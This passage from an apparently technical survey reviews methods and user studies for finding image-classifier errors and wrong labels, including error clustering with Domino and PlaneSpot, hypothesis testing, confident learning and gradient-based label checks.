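Missed images also distort comparisons, because they are counted in the other group. If the detector's and classifier's mistakes are unrelated, using the earlier detector of night photos raises the classifier's measured night accuracy from 70% to about 75%. The 20 night photos it misses also lower measured day accuracy from 95% to 94.4%, so the gap shrinks from 25 points to about 20.

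The detector's mistakes and the classifier's may well be related. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, prove that the bias in a group's measured error rate depends on how much the errors in group membership differ between right and wrong predictions. Measured night accuracy would be 81% if the classifier got all 20 of the detector's missed night photos wrong, and 72% if it got them all right. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) gives some reason to expect a link in images. When vision-language models wrongly reported an attribute, the visual evidence predicted the mistake much better than the models' bias towards "yes" on a blank image did. A photo that misleads one model could therefore mislead the classifier as well.

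Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, found such a link in text. A language model marked which of 35,618 job advertisements offered remote work. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the non-remote jobs, so a check of the flagged advertisements would have found few errors. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and these were better paid than the ones it caught. As a result, the measured pay gap between remote and other jobs was nearly 40% too small. A ProbeScout user who looks only at the images returned by a search could overlook the same kind of error.

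The remedy, as with Know Your Data, is to estimate s and f from random samples on both sides of the cut-off. *AuAu* (2026) uses the standard formula for the correction:

true share = (measured share − f) / (s − f).

For the night photos, this is (0.22 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.20, the correct answer. Rare attributes need much more checking. If 1% of images have an attribute, s is 90% and f is 1%, the tool will report 1.89%. Someone who estimated f as 1.3% would get a corrected figure of 0.67% instead of 1%. Reducing the standard error of f to 0.3 percentage points takes about 1,100 checked non-members. For this reason, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends planning the checking budget around non-members.

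ProbeScout's feedback images can't serve as the random samples, because users and filters pick them for being doubtful. The person checking shouldn't see whether the classifier was right. Farahat found signs that a reader who could see the salaries judged remote status differently from one who could not. To correct the accuracy as well as the size, the developer can then compare the classifier's results with the checked attributes on both sides, weighting each sample by the number of images it represents.

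## Whether people draw correct conclusions from groups of errors

A user can describe a group of errors accurately and still be wrong about the model, because the group can leave out most of the images that fit the description but that the model got right. The conclusion in VISLIX about cars in snow could have been wrong for this reason.

Few studies check whether the conclusions people draw from groups of errors are correct. The DendroMap study, for example, scored the groups that people chose but not what they said about them. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed people groups of errors and asked each person for a hypothesis (a description of a subgroup on which the model does worse). To check each hypothesis, they measured the model's accuracy on a separate selection of images that fit the description.

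### Two ways of clustering errors

The groups came from two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot. Unlike ordinary clustering, both take the model's predictions into account.

Domino starts from CLIP embeddings. As Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Domino*, it then fits a mixture model, which treats the images as coming from several overlapping groups. Each group has its own typical embedding, mix of labels and mix of predictions. How strongly an image belongs to a group is proportional to

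group's share of the data × P(embedding) × P(label)^γ × P(prediction)^γ,

where each P is the probability of that value within the group. The setting γ controls how much the labels and predictions count compared with the image's appearance.

Suppose the model misses the object in 90% of the images in group A and 10% of those in group B, and all the images have the same label. For an image with a missed object, the prediction term favours group A by 9 to 1 if γ is 1. Johnson and colleagues used the default of 10, which raises the ratio to 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, to 1. Embeddings can produce ratios just as extreme, so appearance still affects the grouping. But the formula can separate a failure from a success that looks similar. Domino ranks the groups by the discrepancy between predictions and labels, largest first.

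Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) introduced PlaneSpot in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*. PlaneSpot reduces the embeddings of the model under study to two dimensions with scvis, a relative of t-SNE, adds the model's weighted confidence as a third dimension, and clusters the result. It ranks the groups by error rate times number of errors, so a group with 30 errors in 100 images (0.3 × 30 = 9) ranks above one with 10 errors in 20 (0.5 × 10 = 5).

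Domino and PlaneSpot had both done well in tests with planted faults. Domino found 36% of 1,235 planted subgroups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Plumb and colleagues trained models on COCO photos with deliberately wrong labels for certain subgroups, and PlaneSpot found 48% of these subgroups while Domino found 38%. Such tests don't involve people, but a person using these algorithms has to work out what the images in a group have in common.

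### How the study worked

Johnson and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, to recognise which objects a COCO photo contains. They chose five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Every photo in a group contained the group's object, so every error was a failure to recognise it.

For each object, the researchers took the top four groups from Domino and the top four from PlaneSpot. They also made four groups of randomly chosen errors, to imitate someone who looks through misclassified images in no particular order. This gave 60 groups in total.

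The participants were 15 computer science students with some experience of machine learning. Each described 12 groups, four from each method, without knowing which method had produced them. For each group, they first saw 40 random photos of the object and the model's accuracy on it. They then saw 20 images from the group, with the errors outlined in red, and wrote one description that fitted as many of the 20 images as possible. They also marked the images that matched their description and rated how hard the group was to describe. Three people described each group, which produced 180 descriptions.

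To check a hypothesis, the researchers ranked photos of the object by their CLIP similarity to the description. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that fitted, without seeing which method the hypothesis came from or which photos the model had got right. They then calculated

accuracy gap = accuracy on 100 typical photos of the object − accuracy on the photos that fit the description.

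The typical photos were those most similar to a plain phrase such as "a photo of broccoli". A hypothesis counted as correct if the gap was more than 20 percentage points. The researchers left out 44 of the 180 hypotheses because they found fewer than 15 suitable photos for each.

| | Domino | PlaneSpot | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct hypotheses | 73% | 49% | 35% |
| Standard error | 6.8 points | 7.9 points | 6.7 points |
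| Images that fitted the description, out of 20 | 12.9 | 12.8 | 8.8 |

Only Domino was significantly better than random errors (p < 0.001). PlaneSpot scored 14 points higher than random errors, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). The difference between Domino and PlaneSpot fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). All four researchers had also designed PlaneSpot, so the result went against their own method.

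Domino also did better than PlaneSpot here, although PlaneSpot had done better in the tests with planted faults. CLIP may explain this, because it was trained on captions and may group images by differences that people can easily describe. The result is also a reason not to choose a tool for human users based on an automatic benchmark.

About a third of the hypotheses were correct even when they were based on random errors. Domino's groups raised that share by 38 percentage points, but more than a quarter of the hypotheses based on them still failed the test.

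### Coherent groups and false hypotheses

Developers of these algorithms had often judged a group by its coherence. Johnson and colleagues measured coherence by counting how many of 20 images a participant marked as fitting. Domino's and PlaneSpot's groups were more coherent than random errors, and participants found them easier to describe.

Among the hypotheses based on Domino and PlaneSpot, however, coherence did not predict correctness. It had a correlation of 0.08 with the size of the accuracy gap and 0.06 with whether the hypothesis was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted the description, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% overall. The two algorithms' groups were also equally coherent on average, although Domino's led to correct hypotheses much more often than PlaneSpot's.

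Plumb and colleagues had already described how this can happen. Suppose that a model is right about 90% of photos of zebras with people. An algorithm that returns only the other 10% makes the accuracy look like 0%. The table extends their example with invented numbers, for a model that recognises 85% of all zebras:

| | Zebras with people | Zebras in fog |
|---|---|---|
| Photos in the whole subgroup | 200 | 40 |
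| Photos the model gets right | 180 | 16 |
| True accuracy | 90% | 40% |
| Photos on display | 20 errors | 20 errors |
| Accuracy on display | 0% | 0% |
| Photos on display that fit the description | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The two displays are equally coherent and show equally poor accuracy, but the model is unusually bad at zebras in fog and slightly better than average at zebras with people. The displays hide this difference because they leave out the 180 and 16 photos that the model got right. Real groups usually include some correct predictions, which weakens the effect, but any algorithm that favours errors will understate the accuracy of the subgroup they come from.

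Coherence may still be useful, because with about 85 hypotheses, a measured correlation of 0.06 is compatible with a true value from about −0.15 to 0.27. The measure of correctness was also noisy, which would tend to hide a weak relationship. If a model gets 60% of a subgroup right, its accuracy on a sample of 15 images has a standard error of 12.6 percentage points, so some hypotheses near the 20-point threshold must have been judged wrongly. Users need some coherence to describe a group at all, but they still need to test their description when the group is very coherent.

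### Different people, different hypotheses

All three viewers gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. For one of these, all three said the model did badly on broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the 40 groups, each viewer gave a different description.

This count was generous because a pair of descriptions counted as equivalent if either of two annotators thought so. At least one annotator accepted 48 pairs, but both accepted only 26, so a stricter rule would have shown even less agreement between the descriptions.

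Some of the disagreement may come from the instructions. In a pilot study, people often wrote two-part descriptions, such as "silhouetted giraffe OR giraffe with striped animal". The final version asked for a single concept, so people looking at a mixed group had to pick one. Plumb and colleagues had found that algorithms often merge two separate faults into one group, and two people can describe such a group differently and both be right. A team could therefore ask several people to describe each group and test all their answers.

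### How firm the percentages are

The 44 dropped hypotheses were spread unevenly across the three methods. The published percentages fit 32 correct hypotheses out of 44 kept for Domino, 20 out of 41 for PlaneSpot and 18 out of 51 for random errors, although the appendix gives slightly different totals. Each method started with 60, so 16 were dropped for Domino, 19 for PlaneSpot and nine for random errors. If all the dropped hypotheses were false, the proportions correct would be 53%, 33% and 30%. Domino would keep a clear lead, but PlaneSpot would be hardly better than random errors. The dropped hypotheses probably describe rarer subgroups, which developers are least likely to find without help.

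The share of correct hypotheses also depends heavily on how the researchers found and compared the images. They tried two alternatives:

| Search and comparison | All | Domino | PlaneSpot | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | 51% | 73% | 49% | 35% |
| Same search, compared with all photos of the object | 37% | 53% | 41% | 20% |
| Contrastive search, compared with all photos of the object | 68% | 89% | 67% | 48% |

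The second row differs from the first because CLIP tends to favour clear, typical pictures. The model recognised broccoli in 88% of the 100 typical photos but in only 58% of all broccoli photos. If it recognised 60% of the photos that fit a description, the gap would be 28 points by the main method, making the hypothesis correct, but −2 points by the second, making it false.

The contrastive search ranks photos by how much better they match the description than they match the plain name of the object. It found enough images for 160 of the 180 hypotheses, but these images were harder for the model. In a small trial with five hypotheses, the model's accuracy on the matching images was 30% with this search and 47% with the ordinary one. The order of the three methods stayed the same throughout, and Domino always did significantly better than random errors. The study is therefore good evidence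 that Domino helps, but weaker evidence about how often people are right. A hypothesis counted as false may also describe a real weakness of less than 20 points.

Two other features of the analysis may make the results look stronger than they are. The paper's definitions suggest that the researchers looked for matching photos in the same test set that the algorithms had searched, so some of the photos people were shown may have counted as evidence for the hypotheses they inspired. The significance tests also treated every hypothesis as independent, although three people described each group and each person described 12 groups. With only 20 groups per method, the true uncertainty is probably larger than the published p-values imply.

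The participants were students looking at everyday objects. A doctor looking at X-rays might notice different things and form better hypotheses. The display was also a fixed grid of 20 images, and participants couldn't search for other examples, as users of VISLIX can, so the results show how people judge from the group alone. Several participants asked for more images, and one wanted to "see how good my label (hypothesis) was".

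### Finding errors is easier than explaining them

Other studies have tested whether displays help people find errors, without asking them for a correct explanation. Chen, Suh and colleagues (2018), in *AnchorViz*, worked with web pages instead of images. Their tool, from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, draws pages as points inside a circle. A user drags an example page to the rim to make an "anchor", and other pages move towards the anchors whose words they share:

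position of a page = the sum of (similarity to anchor / total similarity to all anchors) × position of anchor.

With two anchors, a page that has a similarity of 0.6 to "restaurant menus" and 0.2 to "desserts" sits three quarters of the way from desserts to menus. Colour shows the classifier's prediction. If the classifier is supposed to find recipes, an accepted page that sits near "restaurant menus" is worth opening.

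Sixteen employees of a large software company spent 20 minutes looking for the mistakes of a classifier that recognised pages about cooking. The classifier was wrong on 25.5% of the unlabelled pages. Participants found 40.9 errors each on average, and all but one collected pages with a higher share of errors than any of the automatic samplers did. The best-known sampler, uncertainty sampling, picks the pages the classifier is least sure about, and the classifier was wrong on 47.8% of those.

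This comparison favours the participants, who were asked to label pages on which they disagreed with the classifier. They could read a page and skip it if the prediction was right, while the samplers had to choose pages without reading them. A fairer figure is the error rate among all pages, opened or not, whose prediction conflicted with the nearby anchors. For 12 of the 16 participants, this rate was above 25.5% on average, but these pages included only about 13% of all the errors.

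Chen and colleagues also retrained the classifier on the pages each participant had found. All 16 new classifiers were more accurate than one trained on the uncertainty sampler's picks, but only three beat those trained on random picks. The anchors did help people find errors that remain after retraining because the classifier has no feature for the relevant concept. Such errors made up only 8.7% of the uncertainty sampler's picks, and all but one participant found them at a higher rate than any sampler did.

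The researchers had planned a controlled comparison with uncertainty sampling but dropped it when pilot participants took too long to learn the tool. In a longer paper, also called *AnchorViz*, Suh, Ghorashi and colleagues (2019) added a second study, in which people using the tool early in training built classifiers comparable to those built with uncertainty sampling and keyword search, and needed fewer labels.

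*Evaluating how interactive visualizations can assist in finding samples* (Song, Ramos and Bodik, 2023) compared two groups of ten people searching for errors in Sprite, a system for training models on video frames. One group used only a query language. The other also had a timeline of the model's predictions and a scatterplot comparing two models. When the two models disagree about whether a frame contains a worker, one of them must be wrong.

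The frames came from 40 minutes of video of a hospital construction site. Participants had 20 minutes to find errors in a model that classified workers by their size in the frame, and another 20 for a model that detected workers. The researchers sorted the participants' explanations into 11 patterns, such as motion blur or low light. The averages below come from their totals:

| Average per person | Query language only | With the visual displays |
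|---|---|---|
| Classification: images found | 7.0 | 22.3 |
| Classification: patterns found, out of 11 | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Detection: images found | 15.9 | 35.7 |
| Detection: patterns found, out of 11 | 4.7 | 7.0 |

The number of patterns is the better measure, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical and the timeline makes it easy to collect many at once. Song and colleagues report no significance test for these figures, but people did better with the displays on both tasks. They also reported significantly less mental demand and effort when using them. The researchers had provided example queries and helped with the query language, so trouble with writing queries is unlikely to be the only reason for the difference.

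These results are more encouraging than those of Johnson and colleagues, but they concern an easier question, because anyone can confirm that the model missed a worker by looking at the frame. Nobody tested whether participants' explanations of the errors were right. If a participant blamed motion blur, the researchers recorded that explanation without comparing the model's accuracy on blurred and sharp frames.

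### Knowing how the display was made

People may draw some wrong conclusions because they misunderstand the method that produces a display, such as t-SNE. In August 2026, Xia, Wu and colleagues published *Model Literacy*, a study of whether people who understand such a method draw better conclusions from its output. "Model" in the title refers to this method, not to a classifier whose errors are being analysed.

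The researchers recruited 47 university students and kept 44 sets of answers. The questions concerned scatterplots of wine data made with PCA or t-SNE. Some tested whether people could read a scatterplot, some whether they understood the method, and some whether they could draw a correct conclusion from the plot. One t-SNE question marked two wines and asked what their positions showed about how different they were, to test whether people would wrongly treat distance on the plot as distance in the original data. Every question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

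| Correct answers | PCA | t-SNE |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the method | 68% | 71% |
| Drawing conclusions from the plot | 58% | 57% |

The students answered 97% of the basic scatterplot questions correctly, so poor chart reading can't explain the low scores in the second row. Students who understood the method better also drew better conclusions, with a correlation of 0.65 for PCA and 0.45 for t-SNE. They were no faster, and with PCA they tended to take longer.

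The study doesn't show that teaching people about t-SNE would improve their conclusions, because able or motivated students may do better on both kinds of question. The questions about the method also came first and may have given hints. They measure understanding only roughly, because there were only five for each method and the answers were not very consistent with one another, especially for PCA. Xia and colleagues had told some students in advance to expect questions about PCA and t-SNE, but allowing for this barely changed the correlations.

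The same problem could affect people who look at groups of errors. Johnson and colleagues told participants that each group was designed to correspond to a real weakness of the model, and that some groups might be noisy. A user who also knew that the algorithm favours errors would have reason not to treat the displayed accuracy as an estimate for the whole subgroup. No study has tested whether this knowledge leads to better hypotheses. Even with it, a user would need to see more photos to tell the zebras with people from the zebras in fog.

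### Testing on fresh and contrary examples

The remedy is to test the description on newly collected images. These must be selected only for fitting the description, regardless of whether the model classifies them correctly. In the zebra example, the model would recognise about 36 of 40 new photos of zebras with people, so the hypothesis would fail. It would recognise about 16 of 40 new photos of zebras in fog. Forty images are enough to distinguish these two cases, but detecting a gap of ten percentage points would require several hundred.

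Johnson and colleagues also suggest that tools should look for examples that contradict the user's hypothesis. They note that most existing tools instead retrieve the images most similar to those that support it. One of these is the tool in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022), which suggests further tests as the user works. Forty people tried it with and without the suggestions, and found testing significantly easier with them. Like the search in VISLIX, it is better suited to collecting failures than to measuring how common they are. People tend to look for confirmation, as the psychologist Peter Wason showed with a number puzzle. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) studies the same tendency in how language models choose evidence, so using a language model to search for examples may not remove the bias.

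For "broccoli on pizza", a contrary example could be a photo of broccoli on pizza that the model recognises, or a photo of broccoli in another dish that it misses. Suppose the model misses 60% of broccoli on pizza, 60% of broccoli in pasta and 20% of raw broccoli. The original hypothesis would pass the test, since accuracy on pizza is low. But a developer who collected only pizza photos would fix only part of the problem, because the weakness extends to other cooked dishes, which only the second kind of contrary example reveals.

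A developer can automate much of the search for fresh examples. Zhang and colleagues do this for object detectors by matching each hypothesis to both correct and incorrect predictions. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) do it for text with SemSlicer, which uses a language model to check whether each example in a dataset fits the user's description. They put the cost at $0.26 to $9.56 for 6,000 online comments, compared with $432 for paid annotators.

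One test of SemSlicer used 26 subgroups whose members were already known. Classifiers did significantly worse on seven of these, and SemSlicer's versions of the subgroups revealed all seven weaknesses. SemSlicer also produced one false alarm, for comments about gay people in a test of hate speech detection. The classifier scored 70.6% on the true subgroup, slightly above its average of 69.4%, but 63.8% on SemSlicer's version. SemSlicer's language model had put some comments in the wrong subgroup, which made an average result look like a weakness. A developer who finds a gap this way needs to check random examples by hand, as a user of ProbeScout does.

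## Classifier-guided correction of wrong labels

Testing a hypothesis on new images works only if their labels are right, because wrong labels can make a model look worse on a subgroup than it is. Users of DendroMap, AttributionScanner and VISLIX all found wrong labels, but these tools are mainly for studying errors. *Classifier-Guided Visual Correction of Noisy Labels for Image Classification Tasks* (Bäuerle, Neumann and Ropinski, 2018) presents a tool for finding wrong labels and correcting them immediately.

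The user trains a classifier on the uncorrected labels, then runs it on every image, including those it was trained on. Images whose prediction differs from their label go into a queue for the user to check. This works if enough labels are right for the model to learn the classes, so that it still recognises a frog that someone has labelled "cat". Yuan and colleagues note that Paiva and colleagues had already built a tool that relied on the same assumption and retrained the classifier after each round of corrections. Bäuerle, Neumann and Ropinski add a separate score for each of three kinds of error.

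### Three kinds of error

In the first kind, a labeller misunderstands a class and consistently mislabels it, for example by calling every goose a duck. The score is the number of images with a given label and a given prediction, which is one cell of a confusion matrix. A high count can also mean that the model confuses the two classes, so someone has to look at the images. In MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, some ones and sevens are almost impossible to tell apart, perhaps because Americans and Europeans write them differently.

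The second kind is a single slip, such as one frog labelled as a cat. It barely changes the count in a cell, so the tool scores each image separately:

score = (highest probability + 1 − probability of the recorded label) / 2.

If the model gives "frog" 0.95 and the recorded label "cat" 0.02, the score is (0.95 + 0.98) / 2 = 0.965. If the two probabilities are 0.45 and 0.40, the score is (0.45 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.525. The score is one half plus half the gap between the two probabilities, so misclassified images always score between 0.5 and 1. A high score means that the model gives its predicted class a much higher probability than the recorded label, but the prediction may be wrong. A classifier that relies on backgrounds, like the one for Waterbirds, can classify a waterbird on land as a landbird with high confidence.

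The third kind of error is a duplicate image. The tool computes a similarity for each pair of images with the same predicted class, using a measure such as the structural similarity index, which compares patterns of brightness and contrast. A set of 70,000 digits in ten equal classes has about 245 million such pairs. Even if both labels are right, an image that appears twice in the training set has twice the influence, and a copy in the test set lets the model score well by memorising the image. Larson and Leach (2026) audited a benchmark of 400,000 scanned documents in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* and found that about 35% of the test set had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. The user decides whether a duplicate does harm, since developers sometimes add altered copies on purpose.

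### From the matrix to a single frog

The tool opens with a rearranged confusion matrix. Each row represents a label, and its leftmost cell holds the correctly classified images. The tool sorts the rows by number of misclassifications and the other cells in each row by number of images, both from most to fewest, so the worst combinations are at the top left. It leaves out empty cells. A darker blue means more images, small red bars show the distribution of single-item scores, and an icon marks cells that contain near-duplicates.

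Bäuerle and colleagues chose this layout because people who aren't machine-learning specialists had found it hard to combine the two axes of an ordinary confusion matrix. But each row has its own order, so a user can't read down a column to see everything the model classified as a frog. They tested the design with just over 20 classes and suggest showing only some of the classes in larger datasets.

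Clicking a cell opens a UMAP map of its images, based either on their pixels or on heatmaps of the regions that influenced the model's prediction. A cluster may be a batch of images that one labeller got wrong, while an outlier may be a single labelling mistake. The user can select images, see the model's probabilities for them, and then confirm or change their labels or delete the images. Images the user has dealt with disappear from every view, and the tool redraws the map without them.

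The researchers found a frog labelled as a cat in CIFAR-10 by opening the cell for label "cat" and prediction "frog" and removing outliers in several steps until the frog stood further apart from the cats. It may be the same picture that Wexler found with Facets Dive. The researchers credit the frog's separation partly to randomness in UMAP, so another user might have had to remove more images first. Users can also filter the images by the single-item score, which doesn't depend on the map, or switch to a plain grid.

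Once the user has worked through the queue, a new classifier trains on the corrected labels and produces a new queue that leaves out the images already checked. The length of the queue depends on the classifier's accuracy. On MNIST, a classifier with 99.3% accuracy produced a queue of 490 of the 70,000 images. On CIFAR-10, a deliberately simple network reached only 77.13%, which left almost 14,000 of the 60,000 images to check. Most of the extra images would be classifier errors rather than wrong labels.

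### The test with planted errors

For a user study, Bäuerle and colleagues changed labels in MNIST and added five duplicates:

| Digit in the image | New label | Images |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 1,400 |
| 1 | 4 | 700 |
| 3 | 1 | 700 |
| 8 | 2 | 350 |
| 7 | 3 | 175 |
| Single images from different classes | Various | 5 |
| Total | | 3,330 |

A classifier trained on these labels agreed with 94.37% of them, which left about 4,000 images in the queue. Ten people took part, only two of whom had experience with neural networks. After an introduction of about ten minutes, they had 15 minutes to correct as many errors as possible. On average they changed 2,902 labels, only 27.5 of them wrongly, and reduced the number of wrong labels from 3,330 to 477. Some of the changes counted as wrong seem to have corrected errors in the original MNIST. Everyone removed all five duplicates. Participants rated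 the displays 4.4 out of 5 for helpfulness, though many complained that the program was slow.

The 86% reduction came almost entirely from correcting confused classes, because 3,325 of the planted errors lay in five large blocks and only five were isolated. Participants changed more than three labels a second, so they must have selected whole groups of images and relabelled them together. Someone who fixed the five blocks but missed all five isolated errors would have removed 99.8% of the errors. The researchers don't report how many of the isolated errors people found, so the study provides little evidence about the harder task of finding them.

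The queue also had a much higher share of wrong labels than a well-made dataset is likely to produce. Participants correctly changed an average of about 2,875 of its roughly 4,000 labels, so at least 70% were wrong. A program could have done much of this work alone by replacing every label in the queue with the model's prediction. At an accuracy of 94.37%, the queue holds about 3,941 images, of which at most 3,330 had planted errors, so the program would have left at least 611 wrong labels. Participants left 477, so their judgement helped, but the study had no control group to show how much the displays contributed.

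Bäuerle and colleagues trained a new classifier on each participant's corrected data, and average validation accuracy rose to 99.05%. They present this as evidence of the "enormous impact" of cleaning the data. But a perfect classifier would have scored only about 95.2% against the corrupted labels, since 4.8% of them were wrong. By the same arithmetic as before, the original classifier may have been right about as many as 99.1% of the digits. Nearly all the improvement could therefore have come from scoring the model against better labels, not from training on them. Testing both classifiers on the same clean labels would have separated the two effects.

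### When the model has learned the wrong label

A neural network trained for long enough can memorise individual examples, including a picture of a frog labelled "cat". It then predicts "cat" for that picture, so the picture never enters the queue.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, measured how quickly this happens. They trained an image transformer on versions of CIFAR-10 with different shares of wrong labels, some from human annotators and some random. They then counted how often prediction and label differed on the training images:

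| Labels | Wrong labels | Disagreement after 2 passes | Disagreement after 40 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Human, most accurate set | 8.3% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| Human, least accurate set | 39.4% | 39.5% | 0.6% |
| Random errors | 58.4% | 61.0% | 1.9% |

After two passes through the data, a queue of disagreements would be about as long as the list of wrong labels, but after 40 passes it would be nearly empty, even with more than half of the labels wrong. The classifier in the MNIST study can't have memorised many of the planted errors, or it would have agreed with far more than 94.37% of the labels. It was probably a small network with dropout, like the one the researchers describe for the original MNIST. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which makes memorising harder.

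Bäuerle and colleagues suggest a remedy, although they present it as a way to lengthen a queue that is too short. Users can apply strict regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data, or stop training early.

Early stopping has good experimental support when the errors are random. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) changed 20% of MNIST's training labels to random wrong digits. After five passes through the training data, their network predicted the true digit for 96% of the mislabelled images. After about 18 passes it predicted the wrong label for half of them, and after 200 passes for 98%. Its accuracy on correctly labelled test images peaked at 97.3% after about six passes and then fell to 85.5%, so stopping early would also have given a better classifier.

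Classifier-guided correction works less well when the errors follow a pattern. In another experiment, Baygorrea and Gomes changed 40% of each digit's labels to the next digit. After one pass through the training data, the network predicted almost a fifth of the wrong labels, because it had begun to learn the mistake as a rule. A labeller who calls geese ducks could have the same effect if they mislabel a large share of the geese. In the study by Bäuerle and colleagues, the largest block of wrong labels covered only about a fifth of the nines, so the model could still learn what a nine looks like.

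A model whose training stops early also makes more mistakes. On CIFAR-100 with its original labels, which Li and colleagues treat as correct, the model still disagreed with 8.8% of the labels after two passes. Each of those images would be a false alarm in the queue.

Users of DataDebugger, another tool in the survey by Yuan and colleagues, look for items whose labels they trust instead of working through the queue. An algorithm then spreads those labels to the rest of the dataset, so the result depends on how well the trusted items cover the unusual images.

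### Counting label errors with held-out predictions

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) divides the data into four parts, trains a model on three of them and uses it to predict the labels of the fourth. It repeats this with each part held out in turn, so that every image has a prediction from a model that can't have memorised its label.

Next comes a counting step. Each class gets a threshold, which is the average probability that the model gives the class on images with that label. If the model tends to be very sure about dogs and unsure about wolves, the threshold for "dog" will be high and the one for "wolf" low. The method counts an image towards a class if its probability reaches the threshold, and if several classes qualify, it takes the most probable. In this invented example, the thresholds are 0.60 for fox, 0.80 for dog and 0.30 for wolf:

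| Recorded label | P(fox) | P(dog) | P(wolf) | Prediction | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 | Fox | Fox |
| Fox | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.02 | Dog | Dog (suspected error) |
| Fox | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 | Dog | Nothing |
| Dog | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | Dog | Wolf (suspected error) |

The last two rows show how this method differs from a queue of misclassified images. The third image is misclassified, but the method doesn't count it because 0.70 is a low probability for a dog from this model. The prediction for the fourth image matches its label, but the method flags it because, for this model, the dog probability is unusually low and the wolf probability unusually high.

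The counts form a grid, with a row for each recorded class and a column for each suspected true class. To estimate the number of errors, the method scales up each row to account for the images it didn't count. If 100 images have the label "fox", and the method counts 72 as foxes and eight as dogs but leaves 20 uncounted, it estimates that 100 × 8 / 80 = 10 of them are dogs.

Large counts off the diagonal can expose confused classes, much like the fullest cells in Bäuerle's matrix. The largest in ImageNet was 645 images labelled "projectile" that the method assigned to "missile". Other confused pairs included "tub" and "bathtub", and two classes both called "maillot". In such cases the class definitions need fixing more than the individual labels. For single images, Northcutt and colleagues found that it works well to sort the suspects by the gap between the probability of the recorded label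 and that of the best alternative. For misclassified images, this gives the same order as the single-item score if both use the same predictions.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 after changing 20% of the training labels. The counting step found 86–88% of the wrong labels, and 67–70% of the images it flagged were mislabelled. They then checked a random sample of 500 images that a variant of the method had flagged in ImageNet. Of these, 58% had either a wrong label or another problem, such as showing several objects or belonging to overlapping classes.

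### What held-out predictions miss

Northcutt and colleagues assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, not on the particular image. Real labellers are more likely to mislabel a blurred or ambiguous image, where the model may be unsure too. Holding data out doesn't help against a consistent mistake, because the training parts contain the same mistake. Duplicates can also weaken the method, since a copy with the same wrong label may be in the training parts, so it makes sense to remove duplicates first.

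Consistent mistakes are a particular risk when nobody has defined the classes. The document benchmark that Larson and Leach audited did not define its 16 categories, so they wrote their own definitions. They reviewed all 400,000 documents and judged about 10.5% of the labels wrong, with rates from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. With so many wrong labels in one class, a model could learn some of the mistakes as part of that class.

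The four extra rounds of training also take time, and they require the original training recipe, which someone who takes over a finished model may not have. Li and colleagues propose a check that needs only the trained model and its labelled training images. For a given image and label, the gradient gives the direction and amount by which each of the network's weights should change to fit the label better. Once the model has memorised a label, the gradient becomes tiny, but the relative sizes of its entries still form an informative pattern. The method compares this pattern with the average pattern for each class. It then recomputes the gradient with the closest other class as the label, and flags the image if the new label fits better.

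On the least accurate human labels in the earlier table, after 40 passes, this check found 72% of the wrong labels, and 97% of the images it flagged had one. The disagreement between prediction and label found 1%. Li and colleagues also compared the check with confident learning on 11 sets of noisy labels:

| Average over 11 sets of labels | Confident learning | Gradient check |
|---|---|---|
| Extra work (CIFAR) | Four more models, about 23 minutes | 14 seconds for 5,000 images |
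| Flagged images with a wrong label | 85% | 94% |
| Images flagged, as a share of the number of wrong labels | 93% | 74% |

Multiplying the last two rows suggests that confident learning found roughly 79% of the wrong labels and the gradient check 70%. If people will review every flagged image, finding more errors may justify a few more false alarms. The gradient check is the better choice when nobody can retrain the model, or when a program will delete the flagged images without human review.

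Wrong labels are harder to detect when the classes are similar. On human labels for CIFAR-100, the gradient check found 54% of the errors between unrelated classes, but only 28% of those between classes of the same broader group. A person may also find errors between similar classes hard to judge. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which flags images whose predicted probabilities stay spread over several classes as the model trains, instead of settling on one. The paper reports better detection than existing methods on four sets of medical images, but a user has to record the predictions during training.

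### REC√D: checking suspected errors as short tasks

Label errors in object detection include objects that have no bounding box. A reviewer can check an existing box by looking at it, but has to search the whole image for a missing one. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees et al., 2025) presents REC√D ("rechecked"), which uses a detector to suggest where to look. An error-detection method scores the detector's boxes by how likely they are to reveal a label error, and people then answer short questions about these boxes.

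In a typical question, people see one box with a little of its surroundings and judge whether it contains a real human. Eleven people answer each question, and the share who say yes is used as a probability. To decide whether the box contains a pedestrian, REC√D can add a question about what the person is doing and multiply the two shares. If 10 of 11 people see a human and 9 of 11 say that the human is standing or walking, the probability is 10/11 × 9/11 = 0.74. If people disagree strongly about a box, 11 more people review it.

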